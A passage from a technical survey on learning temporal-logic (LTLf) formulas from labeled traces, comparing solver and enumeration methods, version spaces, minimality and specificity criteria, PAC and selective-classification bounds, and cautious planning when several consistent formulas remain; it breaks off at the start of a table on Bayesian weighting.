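The table gives average times and peak memory for rules over three propositions. The times include about 0.7 seconds for starting the program.

| Size limit | Time, full list | Time, solver | Memory, full list | Memory, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 s | 0.89 s | 281 MB | 315 MB |
| 6 | 0.87 s | 1.6 s | 290 MB | 356 MB |
| 7 | 1.8 s | 3.0 s | 350 MB | 415 MB |
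| 8 | 8.8 s | 22.4 s | 702 MB | 486 MB |
| 9 | 70 s | 2 of 8 runs finished within 600 s | 3.4 GB | 0.6 GB |
| 10 | not tested | 0 of 8 runs finished within 600 s | not tested | 0.7 GB |

The rows for limits 8 to 10 all use intended rules of size 7. The encoding was slower at every limit and saved memory only at limits of 8 and above. The 70-second time for the full list comes from a single run, but the gap is so large that more runs would probably not change the conclusion.

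The solver had little difficulty finding the right formula. In all 16 runs at limits 9 and 10, the learner's hypothesis was equivalent to the intended rule when the run finished or timed out. The rest of each run went into blocking other ways of writing the same rule, because the learner could not stop until it had excluded them all.

These accumulate quickly for one of the intended rules, G F a ∧ G F b. On a finite trace, this rule means only that a and b both hold at the last step. G F(a ∧ b) and G(F a ∧ F b) mean the same, and each of the three formulas can also be written with a and b exchanged. These six formulas together have 56 numberings, and many other equivalents exist, such as G F(a ∧ F b). For each numbering, the solver must find an assignment, the learner must confirm that the decoded formula is equivalent to its hypothesis, and a new clause must exclude that numbering. Raising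 the limit adds longer equivalents, which tend to have more numberings.

An enumerator also generates equivalent formulas, but it builds each formula only once and uses rewriting rules to skip many of the equivalent ones. The solver did not use these rewriting rules. Both versions identified all 20 intended rules in every run up to limit 8, but the solver returned the rule exactly as the person would have written it in 50 of 100 runs, compared with 85 for the full list.

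Roy and Huang's results do not show how a solver would perform with only one numbering per formula. That would remove much of the repeated work, although the solver would still have to block equivalent formulas. Enumerating all the formulas is also the task that suits a solver least. A learner that only needs to know whether any consistent formula accepts a given trace can find out without blocking anything.

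### Other compact representations

Researchers who generate programs from examples of their inputs and outputs often use version-space algebras. These compactly represent all the programs that work on each example, then intersect the representations to find the programs that work on every example. A brief search found no version-space algebra for temporal formulas. The closest match was *Learning Formulas in Finite Variable Logics* (2021), which covers logics that limit the number of variables in a formula. It uses a tree automaton to represent all the formulas that fit the examples. The automaton reads a formula's syntax tree from the leaves to the root and accepts the formula if it fits.

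The same idea should work for LTLf. An enumerator that records every way of building each bit pattern in effect builds a tree automaton, with the patterns as its states. The automaton accepts a formula if its pattern classifies every trace correctly. It represents all the consistent formulas of any size and does not depend on numberings. The difficulty is the number of states, since ten traces of six steps allow up to 2^60 patterns.

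Model counters, which count satisfying assignments without listing them, could measure the size of a version space from its satisfiability encoding. With the encodings described here, however, they would count each formula once for every way of numbering it. To count each formula only once, the encoding would have to allow only one assignment per formula.

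## Returning one formula

Most learners of temporal formulas return a single consistent formula, which is useful because a person can read and check it. Someone who sees F k notices at once that it doesn't mention the goal and can object. Nobody would check all 1,802 formulas up to size 5 that fit the key-and-goal sample.

A planner also needs one formula, or more exactly one automaton. This is a finite-state machine that reads a run step by step and ends in an accepting state if the formula is true. For F(k ∧ F g), three states are enough: no key yet, key but no goal since, and done. The agent searches over pairs of a grid position and an automaton state for a route to "done". In the worst case, the number of states in the automaton for a single formula is doubly exponential in the formula's size. Tracking several formulas means combining their automata, and each additional formula can multiply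 the number of states.

Returning one formula also shortens the search. In a search over all formulas in k and g, a learner that stops at its first success generates at most the four formulas of size 1, because k already fits, while a learner that keeps every consistent formula up to size 5 generates 6,628. The learner that stops early never has to exclude other ways of writing its answer. Excluding them took up most of the time in Roy and Huang's longest solver runs.

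### Choosing the smallest

The most common method is to return a smallest formula consistent with the examples. Using that formula as the task rule assumes that no formula shorter than the intended one fits the labeled runs. This assumption fails in the key-and-goal example because the person never rejected a run in which the agent takes the key and stops. The method therefore works well for people who think to show the failures that rule out shorter formulas.

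The smallest formula also depends on the available operators. The formula a ∨ b has size 3, but in a language without ∨ it becomes ¬(¬a ∧ ¬b), which has size 4. When Bathie and colleagues compared their learner Bolt with that of Valizadeh and colleagues, they remarked that comparing formula sizes made little sense because the two programs use different sets of operators.

For some languages, a formula's size is measured by more than one number. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) describes a learner for formulas that state what a system guarantees as long as its environment meets certain assumptions. An outer loop raises the number of literals (propositions or negated propositions) allowed in each component, and an inner loop tries different numbers of conditions. The learner returns the first solution it finds, so swapping the loops could change which formula it returns. Zhang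 and colleagues' learner, ATLAS, instead lets the user supply an objective along with the examples, and returns a formula that is optimal for that objective within a size limit.

### Choosing a most specific formula

For samples with only positive traces, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues look for a most specific formula within a size limit. One of their two algorithms for LTLf keeps a current formula and asks a solver for another one that fits. There are three cases:

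- If the new formula is equivalent to the current one, the learner discards it.
- If the new formula is more specific, it becomes the current one. The learner adds a trace that only the old formula accepts to a list of negative traces.
- Otherwise, the new formula accepts some trace that the current one rejects. The learner adds this trace to the list, which eliminates the new formula.

The learner generates these negative traces, and no person has judged them. Suppose that the only example is {k};{g}, the class is the six key-and-goal formulas, and the current formula is F k. If the solver next proposes F(k ∧ F g), the learner adds {k} as a negative trace. This also eliminates ¬g U k, which accepts {k}, and the search ends at F(k ∧ F g). If the solver proposes ¬g U k first, the learner adds {g};{k}. It later eliminates F(k ∧ F g) by adding {g};{k};{g}, and the search ends at ¬g U k. Both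 formulas are most specific, and the order of the solver's proposals determines which one the user sees.

The formula returned also depends on the size limit. With both labels of the key-and-goal sample, a limit of 2 gives F k and a limit of 3 gives ¬g U k. A limit of 5 adds F(k ∧ F g) as a second possible answer. In full LTLf, a limit of 12 allows a formula that accepts only the run {k};{g}. The user therefore has to guess roughly how long the intended rule is.

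Roy, Gaglione and colleagues tested their two algorithms on 12 common patterns, with 10,000 accepted traces for each. The faster algorithm returned a formula at least as specific as the original pattern in five cases, and the slower one in three. In the other cases, the returned formula accepted some trace that the pattern forbids. They limited the faster algorithm's search to distinguishing traces of up to eight steps, because the length needed for a guarantee is doubly exponential in the size limit, and they acknowledge that this shortcut gives up the guarantee.

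Whether to prefer a general or a specific formula depends on its use. Suppose the person meant F k ∧ F g and the learner returned the more specific F(k ∧ F g). An agent that satisfies the returned formula also satisfies the intended one, but a monitor that uses it to judge other agents would reject {g};{k}, which is acceptable. If the learner returned the more general F k instead, the monitor would never reject an acceptable run, but the agent may stop too early. A more specific formula guarantees that the agent does what the person meant only if it entails the intended formula. If the learner returns ¬g U k and the person meant F(k ∧ F g), the agent can still take the key and stop.

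### Trading size against specificity

Göbl (2023), in *Learning Temporal Properties from Few, Positive Examples*, removes the size limit by using the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. The learner chooses the formula φ that minimises

L(φ) + L(D | φ),

where L(φ) is the number of bits needed to write down the formula and L(D | φ) is the number of further bits needed to reproduce the data D once the formula is known. A long formula makes the first term large. A permissive formula makes the second term large, because it leaves many possible runs to choose from. Göbl bases the first term on the formula's size and the second, for finite traces, on how many traces of a given length satisfy it.

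In a simple version of this score, each node of a formula over k and g takes log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits to encode, because it can have one of 11 labels (four literals and the operators X, F, G, U, ∧, ∨ and →). There are 16 runs with two steps. If a formula accepts M of them, identifying one accepted run takes log₂ M bits.

| Formula | Size | Bits for the formula | Two-step runs accepted | Bits per run |
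|---|---|---|---|---|
| F k | 2 | 6.9 | 12 | 3.58 |
| ¬g U k | 3 | 10.4 | 10 | 3.32 |
| F k ∧ F g | 5 | 17.3 | 9 | 3.17 |
| F(k ∧ F g) | 5 | 17.3 | 8 | 3.00 |

With the single demonstration {k};{g}, F k has the lowest total, 10.5 bits, against 20.3 for F(k ∧ F g). If the person gives more two-step demonstrations that fit all four formulas, each one adds slightly more bits to F k's total than to the others. F k has the lowest total with up to 13 demonstrations, ¬g U k with 14 to 21, and F(k ∧ F g) from 22 onwards. F k loses its lead, even though it still fits every demonstration, because a person who only wanted the key would probably have shown a run without the goal by then.

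That reasoning assumes the person picks demonstrations evenly from the runs the rule accepts. People who always show an efficient run will make a rule look more specific than it is. The result also depends on the length of the runs. Among the 1,024 runs with five steps, ¬g U k accepts 682 and F(k ∧ F g) accepts 912. Since ¬g U k is also the smaller formula, F(k ∧ F g) is never chosen, however many demonstrations the person gives.

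Göbl's method recovered a range of properties from 50 traces and her complete benchmark from 1,000, while Roy, Gaglione and colleagues used 10,000 traces per pattern. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the older method needed 10,000. Göbl's method also ranks only a sample of formulas, so it can return the intended formula only if the sample contains it. The score is closely linked to choosing the most probable formula, since a code length of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L).

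### The cost of finding one formula

Finding some consistent formula is easy in full LTLf, but finding a small one is hard. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde study all 32 combinations of the operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, without negation, on traces in which exactly one proposition holds at each step. For each combination, they ask whether a consistent formula of at most a given size exists. With a fixed set of propositions, this problem is solvable in polynomial time if the combination contains none of four pairs: X with ∧, X with ∨, F with ∧, and G with ∨. For every other combination it is NP-complete, even with two or three propositions.

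The formula F(k ∧ F g) uses F with ∧, and a robot example shows why that pair is hard. Every run starts in a hall. In the accepted run, the robot then visits rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. In the three rejected runs, it keeps to the same order but skips some rooms.

| Rejected run | Rooms visited | Rooms skipped |
|---|---|---|
| first | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| second | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| third | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |

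A formula built from F and ∧ must require, for each rejected run, at least one room that the run skipped. No single room was skipped in all three rejected runs, but each run skipped room 1 or room 4, so F(r1 ∧ F r4) rejects them all. Finding the smallest formula therefore means finding the smallest set of rooms that includes at least one room skipped in each rejected run. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

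Accepting a formula that is only close to the smallest doesn't make the problem much easier. Mascle and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method for F and ∧ can guarantee a formula within a factor of about ln n of the smallest, where n is the number of rejected runs. For 1,000 rejected runs, that factor is about 7. This result assumes that the number of propositions can grow with the sample. But for X and ∧, they give a polynomial-time method that finds a formula at most 3 times the size of the smallest.

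Mascle and colleagues leave formulas with until as an open problem. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2025), in *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas*, cover until in a somewhat different setting, with infinite runs and a size limit that counts towards the length of the input. They prove that the problem is NP-complete if formulas may use any one binary operator without restriction, whether ∧, ∨, U or one of 11 others. Most of their proofs use runs that stay in a single state forever. Nothing changes over time in such runs, so the difficulty comes from choosing which propositions to mention.

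The problem becomes much easier if formulas may contain only a fixed number of binary operators, none of them temporal. Bordais and colleagues show that it can then be solved in logarithmic memory, and therefore in polynomial time. One reason is that, on infinite runs, any chain of X, F and G is equivalent to some number of X's followed by at most two other operators. The allowed formulas include F k ∧ F g and F(k ∧ F g) but not ¬g U k.

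The same hardness applies to a learner that keeps the whole version space, because listing all consistent formulas up to a given size also shows whether one exists. A learner that returns one formula saves the work of finding the rest.

### What current tools reach

Bathie and colleagues compared Bolt with Scarlet, the learner of Raha and colleagues, on 15,595 learning tasks. Each task had 5 to 100 traces of each label, and the traces were 16 to 64 steps long. Within 60 seconds per task, Bolt solved 92% of the tasks and Scarlet 74%. Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the tasks, and its formulas were no larger than Scarlet's in 98% of cases. Bathie and colleagues report that Scarlet cannot reliably learn formulas larger than size 15.

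The improvement varies by type of task. Each task in one family has a single accepted trace and many rejected traces that differ from it in only a few places. Bolt solved 304 of these 500 tasks and Scarlet solved 3. In another family, the intended formulas have the form F a ∧ F b ∧ F c, with more terms in harder tasks. Scarlet solved 1,304 of these 1,800 tasks and Bolt solved 1,082. The GPU learner of Valizadeh and colleagues solved slightly more tasks than Bolt among the 11,038 it could handle, but it could not run on traces of 64 or more steps.

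Bolt achieves this by no longer guaranteeing that its formula is the smallest. When Bathie and colleagues switched off the stage that combines stored formulas with ∧ and ∨, the program either found a smallest formula or ran out of time. With the stage on, it solved more tasks, and its formulas were on average only 1% larger than the smallest found by any tool.

All these figures measure time and size, not how often the returned formula was equivalent to the one that produced the traces. Neider and Roy classify learners by whether they are sound (the answer fits the examples), complete (they find an answer if one exists) and minimal (no smaller formula fits). A tool with all three guarantees would still return F k for the key-and-goal class.

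### The statistical case for any consistent formula

With enough random examples, it hardly matters which consistent formula the learner returns. Suppose the learner receives m correctly labeled traces, drawn independently from some distribution. A formula's error is the probability that it disagrees with the intended rule on a new trace from the same distribution. Let H be a finite hypothesis class that the learner fixed before seeing the traces.

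1. Take a formula with error greater than ε. It gives the right verdict on one random trace with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The traces are independent, so the formula is right on all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. H contains at most |H| such formulas. The probability that at least one of them fits the whole sample is therefore less than |H| e^(−εm).
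4. This is at most δ if m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many traces, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every consistent formula in H has error at most ε. Roy and Huang's largest search generated 5.1 million candidates. For a class of that size and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 20 × (15.44 + 3.00), or 369 traces.

The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of formulas, so if one more unit of size multiplies the class by seven to ten, the bound rises by only 39 to 46 traces. Lowering the maximum error from 5% to 1% has a larger effect, raising the bound to 1,845 traces.

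The bound covers all consistent formulas at once, so it holds however we choose among them. After 369 random traces, the smallest formula, a most specific one and one picked at random all have the same guarantee. Any two of them disagree on at most 10% of random traces, since each disagrees with the intended rule on at most 5%. Keeping the other formulas would therefore bring little benefit on such traces.

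The bound also gives a reason besides readability to prefer small formulas. Over two propositions, it is 116 traces for the 16 formulas up to size 2 and 236 traces for the 6,628 formulas up to size 5. To get a guarantee for every size limit up to 5 at once, the learner must divide δ among the five limits, which adds about 32 traces to each bound. Small formulas need fewer traces because there are few of them, so any other list of 16 formulas chosen before the traces arrive would have the same guarantee.

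Checking a single formula that the learner has already chosen takes even fewer traces, since the bound with |H| = 1 is 60 fresh traces. For this reason, Roy and Huang end their procedure with a test on fresh random traces.

### When the traces are not random

The guarantee applies only to traces from the same distribution as the sample, and demonstrations seldom come from a useful distribution. If a person shows only successful runs, "true" agrees with the intended rule on all of them, so its error is zero. The bound is correct but useless, because it describes only how well a formula judges further successful demonstrations. Similarly, a person who shows {k};{g} 369 times has supplied enough traces to satisfy the bound, yet all six key-and-goal formulas fit them.

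An agent that acts on the returned formula also changes the distribution of runs. Suppose the sample is random, the intended rule is F(k ∧ F g), and in 0.5% of random runs the agent takes the key but doesn't reach the goal then or later. F k misclassifies only these runs, so its error is 0.5%, far below the 5% limit. It fits all 369 labels with probability 0.995^369, or about 16%, and a learner that prefers small formulas may then return it. An agent that plans for F k takes the key and stops, so it violates the intended rule on every run.

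More generally, if no trace is more than c times as likely in use as it was in the sample, the error in use is at most c times the original error. For an agent that repeats one plan, c can be very large. In this example it is at least 200, so even with an original error of 0.5%, the error in use could be as high as 100%. The statistical argument is therefore much stronger for a monitor that judges ordinary runs than for an agent that chooses its own.

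### Rivals that the output does not show

A user who receives F k for the key-and-goal sample cannot tell that three other formulas also fit. If the person had instead accepted {k} and {g};{k} and rejected {g}, F k would be the only consistent formula in the class. The learner returns F k in both cases, although it is a guess in the first.

Returning one formula also leaves out how many others fit the examples and the runs on which they disagree. For the original sample, the person would need to consider the run {k}, which only two of the four formulas accept, because accepting it means the agent may stop after taking the key. A learner that has discarded the other formulas cannot identify this run.

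A learner can recover part of this information with little extra computation. The faster algorithm of Roy, Gaglione and colleagues uses a constraint that requires the current formula to accept an unknown trace and an unknown formula to reject it. A learner about to return F k could add this constraint to the labelled sample and call its solver once more. In the key-and-goal class, the solver could return F(k ∧ F g) and the run {k}. If it found nothing, every consistent formula within the size limit would accept all the traces that F k accepts, at least up to the chosen trace length. A second search could look for consistent formulas that accept a trace F k rejects.

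## Acting only where all consistent formulas agree

A learner that returns F k gives a verdict on every run, even when other consistent formulas disagree with F k. The unanimity rule accepts a run if every formula in the version space accepts it, rejects the run if every formula rejects it, and otherwise abstains. A monitor using this rule might pass the run to a person when it abstains.

### Why the verdicts are correct

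The rule never gives a wrong verdict if the class contains the intended formula and every label is correct. The intended formula then agrees with all the labels, so it is in the version space. When every formula in the version space gives the same verdict on a trace, the intended formula gives that verdict too.

The unanimity guarantee holds for each trace separately, so unlike the statistical bound for a single formula, it still holds when the distribution of traces changes. The distribution affects only how often the rule abstains.

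New labels only remove formulas, so a trace on which all the formulas agree stays settled as long as any formula is left. The table shows this for the 1,024 possible five-step runs over k and g, when the person means F(k ∧ F g) and gives the same five labels as in the candidate-elimination example.

| Label added | Formulas left | Runs accepted | Runs rejected | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
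| {k};{g} accepted | 6 | 453 | 0 | 571 |
| {g} rejected | 4 | 651 | 32 | 341 |
| {g};{k};{g} accepted | 3 | 912 | 32 | 80 |
| {k} rejected | 2 | 912 | 63 | 49 |
| {g};{k} rejected | 1 | 912 | 112 | 0 |

With the two original labels, the rule rejects exactly the runs without k, because all four remaining formulas require the key at some step. It accepts a run if the agent reaches the goal and picks up the key no later than its first visit there. It abstains on all other runs, such as {k}.

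### From boundary sets to selective classification

Mitchell's boundary sets let a learner apply this policy without checking every formula in the version space. All formulas in the version space accept a trace if every formula in the specific boundary accepts it, and all reject a trace if every formula in the general boundary rejects it. In Mitchell's sport example, six rules remain, and the learner needs to check only the three on the boundaries. All six accept a sunny, warm day with a strong wind and reject a day that is neither sunny nor warm. On a sunny, warm day with a light wind, three rules accept and three reject, so the learner abstains.

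Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, make abstention part of the definition of learning. They call a learner reliable if it answers "yes" only for positive cases and "no" only for negative ones, and may otherwise answer "I don't know". A learner that always answers "I don't know" is reliable, so they also require that, with high probability, the learner gives that answer for only a small fraction of cases.

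Their learner meets both requirements for complicated Boolean rules, with help from a teacher who breaks each rule into simple parts and teaches one part per lesson. For each part, the learner keeps a list of every candidate that fits. In later lessons it uses only examples on which all the candidates for the earlier parts agree, since it is otherwise uncertain whether those parts are true. When it abstains, it can identify the part responsible and request more examples of it.

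A similar division into lessons would help with temporal rules that are too long for a full list. If a rule joins two requirements and the person labels runs for each one separately, the learner needs a much shorter list for each. The learner can accept a run if every formula in both lists accepts it, and reject it if every formula in at least one list rejects it. The person has to give more labels and know how to divide the rule. Rivest and Sloan proved their result for Boolean rules and did not consider temporal ones.

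El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the trade-off between a learner's coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and the accuracy of those answers. They showed that no other rule with the same guarantee as the unanimity rule has greater coverage. If two formulas in the version space disagree on a trace, a rule that gives a verdict on it anyway could be wrong, because both formulas fit all the evidence and either could be the intended one.

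A learner that decides when to abstain in some other way, such as by a confidence score, can also use this result. By always answering where the consistent formulas agree, it increases its coverage without adding errors.

### How often the rule abstains

For a finite class H and random, correctly labelled traces, El-Yaniv and Wiener bound the rate of abstention as follows:

1. Take any subset of H whose members disagree among themselves on more than a share ε of traces. A consistent set of formulas cannot disagree on a labelled trace, so this subset can survive only if all m sample traces fall outside its region of disagreement. The probability of that is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
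2. H has 2^|H| subsets, so the probability that any such subset survives is at most 2^|H| e^(−εm).
3. This is at most δ if m ≥ (1/ε)(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

With that many traces, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the rule abstains on at most a fraction ε of new traces. The bound is the same as the one for a single formula, except that |H| ln 2 replaces ln |H|. The table compares the two bounds for ε = δ = 0.05.

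| Formulas in the class | Traces for any consistent formula to err on at most 5% | Traces for the unanimity rule to abstain on at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96 | 144 |
| 6,628 | 236 | about 92,000 |

The larger figure is pessimistic because 6,628 includes many equivalent formulas, which need counting only once. El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that the number of possible traces can replace |H| if it is smaller. There are 1,364 traces of one to five steps over two propositions, so about 19,000 labels are enough if no run is longer than five steps.

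Some classes do need a number of labels proportional to their size. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this with a class in which each member accepts exactly one case. For example, suppose a robot visits one of 1,000 equally likely rooms in each run, and the person accepts only runs to one particular room. The class contains the formulas F r1 to F r1000, and each rejected run eliminates only one of them. After the person rejects runs to 500 different rooms, 500 formulas remain. On a run to any of the other 500 rooms, one formula accepts and 499 reject, so the rule abstains on half of all runs.

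A learner that returned any of the 500 remaining formulas would be wrong about at most two rooms, or 0.2% of runs. So abstaining is better here only if a wrong verdict is more than 250 times as bad as an abstention. That may be true for a robot that handles medicines, but few people would want such a cautious monitor for ordinary deliveries.

For infinite classes, there is no general bound on how often the learner abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the cases are points on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the intended rule is a straight line between them. However many points the learner has seen, the lines that fit them disagree about almost every other point on the arcs, so the learner almost always abstains. When the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, the learner abstains less often as the sample grows. Full LTLf is like the arc example,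 because its consistent formulas disagree about every trace outside the sample.

### Testing for unanimity with a solver

Hirsh and colleagues showed that a learner can apply the rule by storing the examples and searching twice for a consistent formula, once with the new trace added as a positive example and once as a negative one.

| A formula fits with the trace as positive | A formula fits with the trace as negative | Verdict |
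|---|---|---|
| yes | no | accept |
| no | yes | reject |
| yes | yes | abstain |
| no | no | no formula fits the sample itself |

El-Yaniv and Wiener call this approach lazy because the learner does no work until it has a trace to judge. For linear classifiers, each search is a fast geometric test. For temporal formulas, the learner can search using the satisfiability encoding at each formula size up to its limit.

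If the learner already has a consistent formula, one search is enough to decide whether to label a new trace. The formula gives the trace one label, so the learner only has to search for a consistent formula that gives the other. Suppose it has F k in the key-and-goal example. F k accepts {k}, so the learner adds {k} to the sample as a negative trace. The solver finds that F(k ∧ F g) fits, so the learner abstains. F k rejects {};{g}, so the learner adds that trace as a positive one. No formula in the class fits, so the learner rejects {};{g}. The trace {k};{g} is already positive in the sample, so the learner accepts it without a search.

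To abstain, the learner needs only one rival formula, which it can keep and try first on later traces. A unanimous verdict can take longer, because the solver must prove that no rival of any permitted size exists. If the solver runs out of time, the learner can abstain and keep its guarantee. A failed search by a fast, incomplete learner such as Bolt doesn't prove unanimity, because Bolt may have discarded the rival. If Bolt does find a rival, that is enough for the learner to abstain.

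### From verdicts to plans

An agent has to produce runs as well as judge them. Suppose the key is three moves away and the goal is five moves beyond it. An agent that plans for F k alone stops after three moves. An agent that plans for all four remaining formulas goes on to the goal, taking eight moves in total. If the person wanted only the key, the last five moves are unnecessary but harmless.

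A plan for every formula in the specific boundary is enough, since those formulas entail the rest. In the example they are F(k ∧ F g) and ¬g U k. A learner without the boundary can find a suitable plan by alternating between a planner and a solver:

1. Find a consistent formula and a plan that satisfies it.
2. Temporarily add the plan's run to the sample as a negative trace, and search for a consistent formula.
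3. If none exists, every consistent formula accepts the run, so carry out the plan.
4. Otherwise, find a plan that satisfies the new formula and all the formulas found so far, and return to step 2. If there is no such plan, stop.

In the example, the learner might start with F k and the run {k}. The solver finds F(k ∧ F g), which rejects this run, and the planner extends the run to the goal. No consistent formula rejects the new run, so the search ends after two formulas, although four fit the examples. Each round adds a formula that rejected the latest plan, so the learner never adds the same one twice, and the procedure must end if the class is finite. The procedure assumes that the agent can predict the run its plan will produce.

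Agents may also be unsure what a proposition means. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes a learner that finds the shortest temporal formula consistent with successful demonstrations and learns the region of space in which each proposition holds. When the structure of the formula is fixed, the learner can identify conservative regions, where the proposition is certain to hold. A robot that must reach a cup can then aim for a point that counts as "at the cup" under every estimate that fits the demonstrations.

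An agent has less freedom to abstain than a monitor, because standing still is also a run. In the key-and-goal example, all four formulas reject that run. When an agent can't find a plan that every formula accepts, it has to ask for help or risk following a plan that at least one formula rejects.

### When no plan satisfies every formula

Suppose that the only way to the key passes through the goal. The agent can produce {g};{k};{g}, which satisfies F k, F k ∧ F g and F(k ∧ F g), but it cannot satisfy ¬g U k. It therefore cannot satisfy all four formulas in this grid, though it could in others. If the person meant F(k ∧ F g), requiring all four prevents the agent from doing what they wanted because of one wrong formula.

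Robots that learn constraints from demonstrations often face this problem. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, compute all the obstacles and force limits that could explain the demonstrations. A planner from their earlier work enters only places that are safe under all of them. They found that these places can be few or disconnected, which leaves the planner without a route.

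They compared that planner with a policy that weights the possibilities by probability and replans as it senses more. In simulation, a drone had to cross a cluttered space after five demonstrations revealed five obstacles but little about their size. Routes were scored by total squared control effort, with lower scores being better.

| Planner | Cost |
|---|---|
| stays where every possibility is safe | 6.29 |
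| assumes that unexplored space is passable | 5.51 on average |
| weights the possibilities by probability | 1.28 on average |

The fully cautious planner used about five times as much effort as the probability-weighted one. Chou and colleagues had the probability-weighted planner avoid every state from which a collision would be inevitable in a simplified model of the drone, so it did not save effort by accepting crashes. The comparison favours this planner in one respect, because they drew the true obstacles evenly from the possibilities that fitted the demonstrations, which is the distribution its policy assumed.

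In another task, the drone carried an unknown weight and had 30 time steps to reach its destination. No route satisfied every possible constraint in that time. The probability-weighted policy violated an average of 0.54 constraints per run, compared with 9.10 for a planner that avoided only the places it knew to be unsafe. These experiments involve obstacles and forces rather than temporal formulas, so they show how much full caution can hinder a robot, but not how often it would do so to the same degree with temporal rules.

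A possible fallback is minimum-violation planning. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, consider a robot with several rules that it cannot all satisfy. A car, for example, may have to leave its lane to pass a parked vehicle, and avoiding a collision matters more than staying in the lane. The user gives each formula φ a reward, and the planner looks for a run with the largest total,

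Rew(run) = the sum of the rewards of all formulas that the run satisfies.

Tůmová and colleagues find this run with one search instead of planning separately for every subset of the formulas. Their runs are infinite, but the same objective makes sense for finite ones. If the only way to the key passes through the goal and each of the four key-and-goal formulas has a reward of 1, {g};{k};{g} earns 3, stopping at the key earns 2, and standing still earns 0. The agent would therefore go back to the goal after picking up the key.

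In their setting the user wants all the rules, whereas only one formula in a version space is the intended one. A total of 3 out of 4 means the run is right under three of the four readings, and the agent is no longer guaranteed to be right under the true one. The total also depends on how many formulas express the same reading. If the class contained both F k and FF k, which are equivalent, the reading "pick up the key" would count twice. The learner should merge equivalent formulas before adding up rewards, and preferably choose rewards that reflect how likely each formula is.

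### Classes that are too rich or too poor

The six key-and-goal formulas are few enough, and sensible enough, for the rule to work well. With all 6,628 formulas over k and g up to size 5, it does nothing but repeat the two labels. Among the 1,802 consistent formulas are these:

- k, which requires the key at step one.
- ¬g, which forbids the goal at step one.
- X G g, which requires the goal at every step from step two onwards.
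- X G ¬k, which forbids the key from step two onwards.
- X(X g → ¬g), which forbids the goal at step two if the agent is also at the goal at step three.

The only trace that satisfies all five formulas is {k};{g}. The formulas k, ¬g and X(g ∨ ¬g) are also consistent, and every trace except {g} satisfies at least one of them. The rule therefore accepts {k};{g}, rejects {g} and abstains on all other traces. An agent required to satisfy every formula would have to pick up the key at step one, reach the goal at step two and then stop, so it could not act at all if the key were three moves away.

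Further labels would eliminate many of these formulas. If the person accepted {};{k};{};{g}, for instance, that would rule out both k and X G g. But the person would have to label more examples just to eliminate rules that nobody had in mind. A size limit is therefore not enough by itself, and someone has to choose the class of formulas to suit the task.

A class that is too narrow is worse, because the rule may then give wrong verdicts. Suppose the person wants the agent to reach the goal on the step immediately after picking up the key. The formula for this, F(k ∧ X g), fits both original labels but is not among the six. All four remaining formulas accept {k};{};{g}, so the rule wrongly accepts it. The learner discovers the problem only if the person rejects this run, which leaves no consistent formula. A wrong label can also cause wrong verdicts. After the mistaken rejection of {g};{k};{g}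 described earlier, the rule would accept {k} because all the remaining formulas do.

Chou and colleagues report a robot arm that detected such a gap. The learner assumed that one box-shaped obstacle explained the demonstrations and planned a route around every place that box might be. On the way, the arm bumped into a second box. No single box could explain the demonstrations, the free space the arm had already crossed and the collision together, so the learner switched to a class with two boxes and recomputed the possibilities. The arm then reached its destination. The learner detected the missing obstacle only because the arm hit it, which would be too late where the first violation does serious damage.

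### Conservative concepts

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed similar caution. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues suggested that AI systems learn conservative concepts, which leave out odd cases that the training examples do not clearly support. The set of runs that every consistent formula accepts is a simple example of such a concept. In the key-and-goal example, the concept is F(k ∧ F g) ∧ (¬g U k). It leaves out {k} and {g};{k};{g}, although the person would have accepted {g};{k};{g} if they meant F(k ∧ F g).

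More recent proposals check actions against every plausible hypothesis instead of every consistent one. Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider blocking an action if a pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible given the data predicts too high a risk of harm. Under the unanimity rule, a far-fetched formula such as X(X g → ¬g) can block an action just as F(k ∧ F g) can. A plausibility threshold can exclude the far-fetched formula, but the agent is then protected only if the intended formula passes the threshold.

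## Weighting the formulas by probability

A learner can give each formula a probability and revise it with every label, instead of setting a plausibility threshold. Far-fetched formulas can then carry less weight than sensible ones, and a single wrong label no longer permanently removes the intended formula.

### From a set to a distribution

Bayes' rule says how to revise the probability of a formula φ after seeing data D:

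P(φ | D) = P(φ) P(D | φ) / Σ P(ψ) P(D | ψ), where the sum runs over all formulas ψ in the class.

The prior P(φ) is the probability of φ before any data, and the likelihood P(D | φ) is the probability of the data if φ is the intended rule. Bayes' rule combines them to give the posterior P(φ | D), the probability of φ given the data. Suppose the likelihood is 1 for formulas that fit every label and 0 for all others. If the prior gives every formula a positive probability, the formulas with a positive posterior are exactly those in the version space.

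To tolerate wrong labels, the learner replaces the 0 with a small number. Suppose it assumes that each label is wrong with probability 0.1 and starts with equal probabilities for the six key-and-goal formulas. Each label that contradicts a formula then divides that formula's probability by nine relative to the formulas that agree with the label. In the table, the person means F(k ∧ F g) but mistakenly rejects {g};{k};{g}.

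| Label added | Version space | F(k ∧ F g) | ¬g U k | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
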